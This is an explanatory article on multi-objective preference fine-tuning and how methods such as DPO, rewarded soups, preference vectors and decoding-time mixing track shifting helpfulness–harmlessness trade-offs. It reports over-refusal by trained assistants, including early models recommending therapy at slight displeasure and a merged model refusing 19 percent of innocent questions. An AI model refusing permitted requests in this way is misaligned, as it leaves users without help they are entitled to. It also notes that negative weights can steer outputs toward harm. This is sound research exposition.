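# Testing whether multi-objective fine-tuning tracks shifting trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness

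## What does it mean for a model to track a shifting trade-off?

Multi-objective fine-tuning further trains a language model toward several goals at once. Two common goals are helpfulness, or how well an answer does what the user asked for, and harmlessness, or how well it avoids causing or assisting harm. These goals conflict on some requests, so whoever trains an assistant has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The right balance can change as users, raters, developers and rules change, and an assistant that struck it last year may now be too cautious or too permissive. A training method tracks the trade-off if its models stay close to the best available behaviour for the current balance as that balance changes.

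### How preferences train a model

Preference fine-tuning starts from a model that already writes fluently and follows instructions. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which gives a preference pair. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected answer tells the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to cope.

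To learn from such pairs, researchers usually assume that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

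If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to choose either. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance. Zeng and colleagues describe a derivation of the formula that assumes the rater perceives each score with some random noise. Under this model, a rater will occasionally contradict herself even if her values haven't changed.

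A reward model is a neural network that learns to estimate $r$. Training adjusts it to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

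$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a copy from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, training can push the model toward answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

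Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy itself, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that a developer can minimize directly on the pairs:

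$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each step of direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

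This loss does not include time. Rafailov and colleagues assume a static dataset of comparisons, all drawn from one distribution of preferences, so a label from three years ago counts as much as one from yesterday (time-discounted DPO, a later variant, gives recent pairs more weight). The reward-model loss relies on the same assumption. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) traces it to a general premise of RLHF, that people can immediately give stable judgments of an answer.

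### Why the two goals conflict

Suppose a user asks how to get through a locked front door without the key. One answer explains, step by step, how to open the common types of lock. The other suggests calling a locksmith or the landlord. A rater judging helpfulness will probably choose the instructions, since most people who ask are locked out of their own home. A rater judging harmlessness may well choose the locksmith answer, since a burglar could use the same instructions. The two raters can therefore label the same pair in opposite ways without either making a mistake.

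Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For one set of comparisons, crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful answer. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The researchers trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10 percent, with about 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. A reward model trained on only one kind of data scored far below the roughly 50 percent expected on the other kind if the goals were merely unrelated.

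Training on a mixture largely fixed the reward models, but the assistants were harder to get right. Some early ones recommended therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to over-optimizing for harmlessness, since a flat refusal already scores very well on harmlessness and refusing is easier to learn than helping.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The starting model scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. Training for helpfulness alone changed these scores to 9.52 and −11.77, while training for harmlessness alone changed them to −7.21 and 13.05. Their method, which balances the two goals during training, reached 7.48 and 7.92. The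 goals do conflict, but far from completely, and a good compromise gives up much less than training for either one alone.

### Weights and the Pareto front

The usual way to express a compromise is scalarization, which combines several objectives into one score. With a weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, a policy's score is

$$S_w = w \cdot \text{helpful} + (1-w) \cdot \text{harmless}$$

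For example, a forthcoming policy A might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness. A balanced policy B might score 0.7 for both, and a cautious policy C might score 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness.

| Policy | Helpful | Harmless | Score at w = 0.8 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | **0.80** | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.70 |
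| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 | **0.80** |

As the weight on helpfulness falls, the best policy changes from A to B to C. None of these policies beats another on both goals, so all three lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A fourth policy at (0.6, 0.6) would not be on the front, because B is better on both goals.

A weighted sum can miss policies on the front. If B were at (0.6, 0.6) instead, nothing would beat it on both goals, so it would still be on the front, but no weight would select it. At $w = 0.5$ it would score 0.60, against 0.65 for both A and C, and at any other weight one of those two would score even higher. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives the general result that if the front bends inward, a weighted sum can miss compromises in the middle and tends to land on the extremes.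 This would be awkward for tracking, since a tiny change in weight around 0.5 would switch the best policy from A to C.

*ParetoHqD* (2025) warns that inward-bending fronts may arise in language-model alignment too. Figures from Li and colleagues suggest that the middle is reachable on at least one dataset. The midpoint between their two single-goal models is about (1.2, 0.6), and their compromise, at (7.48, 7.92), scores much higher on both objectives. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids the problem by maximizing one objective while keeping the others above a floor. If harmlessness must be at least 0.5, that rule picks the B at (0.6, 0.6), which no weight could pick. The floor would then drift instead of the weight.

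The effect of a weight also depends on the units of the scores. If a developer replaces the harmlessness reward model with one whose scores are spread twice as widely, a weight of 0.5 gives harmlessness twice as much influence on the combined score as before, even though the developer didn't intend to change the trade-off.

### What counts as tracking

If the weight on helpfulness goes from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2 over a year, a model that tracks perfectly moves from A to B to C and scores 0.80, 0.70 and 0.80. A model stuck at A falls short of those scores by 0, 0.05 and 0.30, and a model stuck at B falls short by 0.10, 0 and 0.10. Dynamic regret is the running total of these shortfalls, and adaptation lag is the delay before a model reaches the new best policy.

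The model stuck at B ends the year with a smaller total shortfall than the one stuck at A (0.20 against 0.35) even though it never responded to a change in the weight, so a decent average score is weak evidence of tracking. The size of the change also matters, because A stays the best of the three policies until the weight falls below 0.6. A test that moved the weight only from 0.8 to 0.65 could not distinguish a model that tracks the target from one that doesn't.

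### Four things that can change

The simplest change is in the weights. For example, a developer might launch a version of the assistant for schools and care more about harmlessness there. Every answer keeps its scores, and only their relative importance changes. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, complain that existing methods lock a model into one trade-off at training time, so that even this change requires retraining. The effect of changing the weights seems to depend on the size of the model. Bai and colleagues multiplied the harmlessness part of the reward-model loss by factors from 1 to 10, which in the terms used here lowers the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to about 0.09. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in their smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5 percent in their largest (52 billion).

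The standard for what counts as harmful can also change while the weights stay the same. Suppose a company decides that opening locks is an ordinary hobby and that explaining it is fine, so the step-by-step answer no longer counts as harmful. If this raises policy A's harmlessness score from 0.4 to 0.7 and the other two policies keep theirs, then at equal weights A scores 0.80 and overtakes B. Changing the weights would be a poor substitute for changing the standard, because weights apply to every request and the decision was only about locks. The model needs new labels or a new reward model. It can be hard to tell when such a change happened. Bai and colleagues wrote no definition of harm and mostly let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions, so the standard could have changed in their data without being recorded.

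A policy's scores also depend on the mix of prompts, because they are averages over the requests it receives. If A scores 1.0 for harmlessness on everyday requests and 0.2 on borderline ones, its average is 0.4 when three in four requests are borderline and 0.8 when only one in four is, even though the rules, the weights and the model are the same. In training data, changing the mix also effectively changes the weights, since more pairs of one kind contribute more to the total loss. The mix in the Anthropic data shifted this way during the project. The earliest batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, a later one had 52,000 and 2,000, and the last had 22,000 and none.

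Finally, raters' judgments can change, either because new raters replace old ones or because the same raters change their views. Bai and colleagues note that their pool of crowdworkers changed. They found only about 63 percent agreement between those crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers, so replacing one group with the other would have reversed more than a third of the labels on comparisons that both groups judged.

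It is harder to tell whether individuals really change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) examines this question by having people choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The subject is very different from chatbot answers, but the format is the same forced choice between two options. The analysis covers 404 participants who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that were repeated every time. On the repeated comparisons, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often on the difficult ones.

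That figure alone doesn't show that anyone's values changed. A Bradley-Terry rater with fixed preferences, who picks her favourite 80 to 94 percent of the time, would produce about the same rate. Keswani and colleagues found better evidence by fitting a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session. The models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which steady noise should not cause. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others looked erratic. A developer would presumably want to follow a considered change of mind and ignore fatigue, but often can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

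The same difficulty applies to the other changes. If raters used to prefer the lock instructions and now prefer the locksmith, the flipped label could equally reflect a new weight, a stricter standard or a new set of raters. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes recording how long people take to answer. Its theoretical analysis indicates that the underlying reward can be recovered with response times where it can't be from choices alone. A simulated test avoids this problem because the experimenter knows what changed.

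### Target drift and model drift

All four changes are forms of target drift, in which the trade-off or standard the model should meet moves over time. Model drift is a change in the model's own behaviour, whether or not the target has moved. Much of the literature that uses the word "drift" covers only model drift. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with safety-aligned models that become less safe when developers fine-tune them on another task. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" for any movement away from the reference model and sets a limit on it before training starts.

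"Constraint drift" is the easiest of these terms to misread, because it comes from work on DPO with several criteria. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, use it for a model that gets worse on a separate score, such as brevity, correctness or safety, while it learns from preference pairs. The dataset and the target stay fixed throughout. The drift is caused by conflict pairs, in which the preferred answer has the worse score. Training on these pairs worsens the model's score, training on the remaining pairs improves it, and the outcome depends on how many there are of each and how large the score differences are.

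On PKU-SafeRLHF, with helpfulness as the preference and safety as the separate score, Liu and Yan found conflict in only 2.5 percent of pairs. Ordinary DPO barely changed the safety cost, which went from 0.4956 before training to 0.4928 after. Li and colleagues, by contrast, saw harmlessness collapse after training for helpfulness alone on a dataset of the same name, but the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers and can find helpful but harmful ones that no rater saw. Liu and Yan measured only how probability shifted between the two answers already in each pair. Their result is reassuring about DPO on those pairs, but I would not extend it to answers the model writes after training.

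Target drift and model drift can look identical on a chart of scores, and both can happen at once. Suppose an assistant behaves like policy A and scores 0.80 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.8. If the weight falls to 0.5 and the model stays the same, the score drops to 0.65. If the weight stays at 0.8 but retraining turns the model into B, the score drops to 0.70. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can keep the old answers and the old standard, then score both old and new answers under both standards. A lower score for the old answers under the new standard points to target drift, while new answers scoring below the old ones under the old standard point to model drift.

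Protecting a model against drift may also make it harder for the model to track a shifting trade-off. The $\beta$ term in RLHF and DPO penalizes any departure from the reference model, including changes that a new target requires. If the target keeps moving in one direction and the reference stays fixed, the penalty grows with each update. A developer can lower $\beta$ or adopt a newer reference model, but either choice also weakens the protection against unintended changes in behaviour.

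## How do multi-objective training methods respond when the weights change?

Suppose a developer has trained an assistant with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and now wants 0.5. If the weights are part of the training loss, the developer has to train a new model. If the method instead uses the weights to combine several finished models, the developer only has to change a number in the formula, and if the model reads the weights in its prompt, a line of text.

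A method that can adjust to new weights with little compute may still be unable to adapt to a new definition of harm, because that changes the scores that the weights combine. Most methods also need someone to notice that the desired trade-off has changed and specify the new weights.

### Training at fixed weights

The most direct approach applies scalarization to the reward. A developer trains one reward model for each goal and runs RLHF on the weighted sum of their scores:

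$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[w\,r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_{\text{harmless}}(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Multi-objective RLHF keeps the weight $w$ fixed throughout a training run, so each new weight requires a new run. Covering the range of weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs with two objectives, 66 with three and 286 with four.

Conflict between the objectives can also interfere with training. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps, and each objective has a gradient, the direction of change that improves it fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, a step along their weighted sum can improve one objective and worsen the other. Several newer methods alter the step to limit this effect.

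Li and colleagues developed one of them, Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), which produced the balanced scores of 7.48 and 7.92 given earlier. GAPO takes no weights. At each step, it rescales the two gradients and searches for the mix of them with the smallest length. A small step along this mix improves both objectives unless its length is zero, in which case no small step can improve both. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GAPO raised the share of harmless answers from 69 to 84 percent.

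A second version, P-GAPO, does take weights. It shrinks or stretches each gradient $g$ to a length of 1 and then adds them in the chosen proportions:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\left(w\,\frac{g_{\text{help}}}{\|g_{\text{help}}\|} + (1-w)\,\frac{g_{\text{harmless}}}{\|g_{\text{harmless}}\|}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\eta$ is the step size. A reward model with more widely spread scores produces a longer gradient, so dividing by the gradient's length largely removes the effect of differing units.

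The division also changes the effect of a weight. At $w = 0.8$, the helpfulness part of each step always has a length of 0.8 and the harmlessness part a length of 0.2, so the step raises helpfulness even if the two parts point in opposite directions. With accurate gradients and small steps, helpfulness would keep rising until its own gradient reached zero, however much harmlessness the model lost. The final trade-off therefore depends on when the developer stops training as well as on $w$.

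Li and colleagues trained a separate P-GAPO model at each of four helpfulness weights. P-GAPO did better than multi-objective RLHF at 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8, where one objective dominates and there is less conflict. The reward models that guided the training also scored these results, so it is unclear whether users would notice the difference.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, work directly from preference pairs. Each objective has its own labels and its own DPO loss. Their method, RACO, first computes the ordinary weighted gradient, $g_0 = w\,g_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,g_{\text{harmless}}$. It then finds a second mix of the two gradients, with shares $p_i$, that favours whichever objective would otherwise benefit least from the step. The method caps each share at that objective's weight and adds the result as a correction:

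$$\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i), \qquad \tilde G = \sum_i \tilde p_i\, g_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}\right)$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. The cap on the shares matters most when the weights are very unequal. If the developer sets weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, but the uncapped correction has shares of 0.3 and 0.7, most of the correction serves harmlessness. Capping the shares at 0.3 and 0.2 gives helpfulness the larger part again. Chen and colleagues also prove that if training settles, it does so at a point where no small change would lower the weighted loss. The weights therefore determine where RACO can settle, which P-GAPO doesn't guarantee.

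The experiments used four-billion-parameter models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, trained separately for each weight. GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers against those of two other DPO methods. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53.0 and 76.5 percent of the comparisons. At 0.5 and 0.2, some of its win rates fell below 50 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower win rates to their instruction that the judge put harmlessness first, since the rival models became slightly more harmless but much less helpful. The judge received the same instruction regardless of the weight used in training, so the win rates measure general quality better than they measure how closely the models followed the weights.

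One advantage of training from scratch is that a single run can account for both new weights and a new definition of harm, if new labels or a new reward model are available.

### Why "dynamic" weights usually don't track anything

When papers describe their weighting as "dynamic" or "adaptive", as many do, they usually mean that an algorithm adjusts the weights during one training run to reach a fixed goal. The label therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method can handle shifting trade-offs.

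Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, is a good example. It maximizes helpfulness while keeping a harmfulness cost at or below zero. A multiplier $\lambda$ determines how much the cost counts, and training updates it after each batch in roughly this way:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,\bar c)$$

The multiplier rises when the average cost $\bar c$ is above zero, giving harmlessness more weight, and falls when the cost is below zero. When Li and colleagues ran Safe RLHF, helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but harmlessness rose only from 1.78 to 1.83. They suspect that the starting model already nearly met the limit, so the weight on harmlessness dropped quickly. The weight changed a great deal during that run, although nobody's view of the right trade-off had changed.

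He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, leave the user out of the weighting altogether. Their method, PAMA, estimates for each objective how much better than expected an answer turned out, a quantity known as the advantage $A_i$, and sets negative values to zero. It then picks the coefficients that solve

$$\min_{c}\; \Big(\sum_i c_i A_i\Big)^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i c_i = 1,\;\; c_i \ge 0$$

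If an answer has an advantage of 0.6 on one objective and 0.2 on the other, PAMA's solution puts all the weight on the second, though a later answer may reverse that. The solution takes so little computation that one graphics processor can fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model. At that size, He and Maghsudi paired harmlessness with the length of the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how PAMA would trade harmlessness against helpfulness. PAMA ended with a higher harmlessness reward than a fixed weighted sum did, but it has no setting for a developer who later decides that harmlessness should count for more.

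If the desired trade-off stayed fixed throughout a training run, dynamic weights would still move, because the model improves faster on one objective than on the other. Tracking would not require the target weights to move. The two can work together. If a developer lowered the permitted cost halfway through a Safe RLHF run, the multiplier would rise in response, and the method would then be following a new target.

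### One model per objective

A developer can avoid retraining for every weight by training one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then combining them. Rewarded soups, another method from 2023, averages their parameters one by one:

$$\theta = w\,\theta_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}$$

Both models have to start from the same parent. Moving from $w = 0.8$ to $w = 0.5$ then only requires computing a new average, but that average may not be any good. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that, under the usual KL penalty, the best policy for a given weight may not be any average of the two models. Even if a good average exists, its proportions may differ from the developer's intended weights. In tests by Li and colleagues, P-GAPO and multi-objective RLHF both produced better fronts than rewarded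 soups along their whole length.

Liang and colleagues merge models in a different way. They train four with DPO: one on helpfulness labels, one on the same labels reversed, and a similar pair for harmlessness. Subtracting the parameters of the unhelpful model from those of the helpful one gives a "preference vector" $\phi_{\text{help}}$, which represents the change in parameters that makes a model more helpful. The harmlessness pair gives $\phi_{\text{harmless}}$. The developer then adds both to a base model:

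$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

The reversed models are useful. If they only mirrored the normal ones, leaving them out would just halve the coefficients. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, the full vectors scored 2.003 for helpfulness and 3.250 for harmlessness, compared with 1.454 and 1.265 when Liang and colleagues used only the normal models.

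Rewarded soups scored 1.814 and 5.573 on the same base model, so it did slightly worse on helpfulness and much better on harmlessness. Part of its lead probably reflects excessive caution. It refused 19 percent of a set of innocent factual questions, compared with 10 percent for preference vectors. People who ranked the answers by hand also found a small difference in harmlessness and a large one in helpfulness. Preference vectors won 78 percent of their pairwise comparisons on helpfulness and 52 percent on harmlessness, while rewarded soups won 38 and 59 percent. (These scores can't be compared with those from GAPO, because the two studies used different reward models.)

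Changing the coefficients $\eta$ takes seconds and needs no graphics processor. Liang and colleagues varied each of them from −1 to 1 and found that both scores changed smoothly. Unlike ordinary weights, the coefficients don't have to sum to one, and there is no rule for finding the pair of values that corresponds to $w = 0.5$. Liang and colleagues call the choice an open problem and used 1 for both after trying a range of values on validation data. A developer who changes the target may therefore have to generate and score answers at many settings before finding the right one.

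Merging also makes it easier to adopt a new definition of harm. The developer can train a new harmless model and a new harmful one, subtract the old harmlessness vector and add the new one. The helpfulness models don't need retraining, but their effect may still change because all the vectors act on the same parameters. When Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and for psychologically supportive answers to a three-billion-parameter model, its helpfulness score fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67.

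The method of Shi and colleagues, multi-objective decoding (MOD), leaves the parameters alone and combines the models' predictions while they write. By the exact solution behind DPO, a model that is optimal for helpfulness is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_{\text{help}}/\beta}$, and the same holds for harmlessness. Raising the two probabilities to the powers $w$ and $1-w$ and multiplying them gives

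$$\pi_{\text{help}}^{\,w}\;\pi_{\text{harmless}}^{\,1-w} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\; e^{\,\left(w\,r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{harmless}}\right)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted reward, so the combination would be exact for whole answers if both models were optimal. Computing it over every possible answer is impossible, so MOD applies the formula to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks the token with the highest product.

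Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door, and the answer can begin with either "First", which leads into instructions, or "Call", which leads to a locksmith. The helpful model gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the harmless model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At $w = 0.8$ the products are 0.53 and 0.27, so the answer begins with "First". At $w = 0.5$ they are 0.28 and 0.42, so it begins with "Call". The first word switches at about $w = 0.61$.

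In 2024, Shi and colleagues reported that, in models with seven billion parameters, MOD achieved 12.8 percent more overall reward than merging parameters when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour had equal weights. Retraining for each weight still gave better results than MOD when the objectives were harmlessness and humour. MOD also needs more memory and compute, since every model has to stay loaded and process every token.

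The formula accepts weights outside the range from 0 to 1, which is a safety problem. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell to −14.88, from −8.26 with the helpful model alone, while helpfulness barely improved. A harmlessness model can therefore be used to make answers more harmful, so a developer who lets users choose the weights needs to restrict the range.

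### Models that read the weights

Preference-conditioned models take the desired trade-off as part of their input, so developers train and run only one model. To change the trade-off, they only need to edit a line at the start of the prompt.

An early example comes from Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*. Their model reads tags that ask for a level of helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, such as level 5 for helpfulness. A first stage of training teaches it to imitate answers whose ratings match the tags. A second stage uses DPO on pairs of answers, ranked by a combined value $R$:

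$$R = \sum_i \omega_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if the tag requests level } c_i \\ p_i & \text{if no tag sets a level} \end{cases}$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is the answer's rating on objective $i$, and $\omega_i$ and $\lambda_i$ set how much each part counts. The tags therefore specify levels rather than weights. If a tag sets helpfulness to level 3, the penalty is the same for an answer rated 5 as for one rated 1.

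The tags had a large effect on the resulting seven-billion-parameter model, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. With the high-helpfulness tag, the model scored 7.11 on general conversation and 3.37 on resistance to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With the high-harmlessness tag, it scored 4.09 and 7.30. Guo and colleagues also report 7.11 and 7.30 together as their model's result, but they used a different tag for each test. To get both scores in real use, a system would first have to recognize which kind of request it had received. Ordinary DPO on the same data, without tags, scored 5.99 and 5.14.

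Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put actual weights into the prompt. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a random set of weights, rounded to one decimal place, and writes them in front of the user's prompt.
2. The current model writes two answers.
3. Separate reward models score both answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They see the original prompt without the weights.
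4. The algorithm computes a weighted total for each answer and marks the higher one as preferred.
5. A DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer, given those weights.

The same two answers can thus train the model in opposite directions, depending on the weights. If instructions for opening the lock score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the locksmith answer scores 0.4 and 0.9, the instructions have the higher combined score at $w = 0.8$ (0.78 to 0.50) and the lower one at $w = 0.2$ (0.42 to 0.80). After enough examples, the model learns which kind of answer scores higher for the weights in the prompt.

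Gupta and colleagues trained Google's small PaLM 2 models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then tested them at 11 weights. Their method, MO-ODPO, produced a better Pareto front than rewarded soups and two other prompt-based methods. Merging models that were each trained on one objective with online DPO gave higher scores at the extremes but a worse trade-off in between. One of the other prompt-based methods responded noticeably less to its weights, which shows that a model's behaviour can still differ from what the chosen weight specifies.

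Changing the prompt can replace retraining only for settings the model was trained to follow. MO-ODPO's training never varied the harmlessness reward model, so a prompt can't redefine harmlessness for the finished model so that lock-picking is acceptable but other burglary advice isn't. The developer would have to retrain the reward model and then the policy. Controllable Preference Optimization would need new harmlessness ratings for its training answers. In both cases the new definition affects the whole model, whereas merged models would only need a replacement for the harmlessness part.

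### Continuing from the current model

Instead of training again from the beginning, a developer can take the current model and train it further on preference pairs that reflect the new target. This costs less, but it can damage what the model learned earlier. A common remedy is to mix in some of the older pairs:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

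If $\rho = 0$, nothing in the loss preserves the old behaviour except whatever penalty there is for moving away from the reference model.

The developer may want some loss on the old objective. The cautious policy C from the earlier example scored 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness. If the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the best policy becomes B, at 0.7 and 0.7, so harmlessness should fall by 0.2. If continued training ends at 0.7 and 0.5, the additional drop is forgetting, because B is just as helpful without it. A chart that shows only the decline in harmlessness doesn't show how much of it is forgetting.

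In single-goal runs by Li and colleagues, training for helpfulness alone reduced the share of harmless answers from 69 to 39 percent. This gives an idea of the possible damage, but the evidence is indirect because the starting model had learned to follow instructions and had not gone through separate harmlessness training.

Further training may also weaken a model's response to stated preferences. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, ordinary DPO improved harmlessness but left the model hard to control through the tags. They suggest that DPO may have partly undone what the model learned in the first stage. If so, a developer who updates a preference-conditioned model needs to keep varying the tags during the update, or the model may become harder to adjust.

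Replaying old pairs protects earlier behaviour, but it also sets the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose the new pairs are all about helpfulness, the old ones are all about harmlessness, and each loss is an average over its own pairs. If the loss on the old pairs is multiplied by $\rho$, the total loss is equivalent to one with a weight of $w = 1/(1+\rho)$ on helpfulness, so $\rho = 0.25$ gives $w = 0.8$ and $\rho = 1$ gives $w = 0.5$. A developer who increases $\rho$ to prevent forgetting therefore also makes the assistant more cautious.

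Fresh labels can convey a new definition of harm without anyone writing it down, but replaying old pairs works against the change. If the company has decided that explaining locks is fine, every old pair that favours referring the user to a locksmith pulls the model back toward the previous standard. The developer can relabel those pairs, remove them or, as in time-discounted DPO, give them less influence.

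### Inferring weights that nobody has stated

Users rarely announce that they now want a helpfulness weight of 0.6. An algorithm can instead estimate the weight from their choices, provided that it already has reward models for both objectives. If $\Delta_{\text{help}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{harmless}}$ are the differences between two answers' scores, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(w\,\Delta_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

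The algorithm estimates the only unknown, $w$, by picking the value that makes the observed choices most likely. Suppose the lock instructions score 2 points higher than the locksmith answer for helpfulness and 2 points lower for harmlessness. The chance that a user prefers the instructions is $\sigma(4w-2)$, which is 77 percent at $w = 0.8$, 50 percent at $w = 0.5$ and 23 percent at $w = 0.2$. If about three quarters of recent users chose the instructions, the weight is probably close to 0.8. Pairs in which one answer leads by the same amount on both objectives don't help estimate the weight, because every value of $w$ predicts the same choices.

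About 100 comparisons like the one above would usually place the estimate within 0.1 of the true weight when $w$ is near 0.5. With 25 comparisons, the margin doubles to 0.2. Using a longer record makes the estimate steadier but slower to respond to changes in the weight. If the weight drops suddenly from 0.8 to 0.2 and half of the comparisons come from before the drop, the estimate will be about 0.5, which matches neither the old weight nor the new one.

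Any method that takes little compute to adjust can use an estimate of this kind. The algorithm could pass the estimate to MOD as the new $w$ or write it into the prompt of a preference-conditioned model. Most of the delay would then come from collecting enough choices.

But a change in the definition of harm can distort the estimate. Suppose users still want a weight of 0.5 but no longer consider lock instructions harmful, so the harmlessness gap shrinks from −2 to 0. They will choose the instructions 73 percent of the time. An algorithm that still relies on the old reward model will infer a weight of 0.75. It will then make the assistant more permissive on every subject, including those where users' views of harm haven't changed.

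### What each kind of change requires

How often the weights change affects which method takes the least training time. On the same eight-billion-parameter model and hardware, Liang and colleagues needed about one hour for a single DPO run and four hours for the four models behind their preference vectors. If each later DPO run also takes an hour, retraining takes less total time for up to three settings of the weights, and merging takes less for five or more. Reinforcement learning was far slower, at 19 hours for Safe RLHF and 31 hours for rewarded soups.

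| Approach | Cost of new weights | Must someone state the new weights? | Can it absorb a new definition of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at fixed weights (multi-objective RLHF, P-GAPO, RACO) | A full training run | Yes | Yes, in the same run, with new labels or a new reward model |
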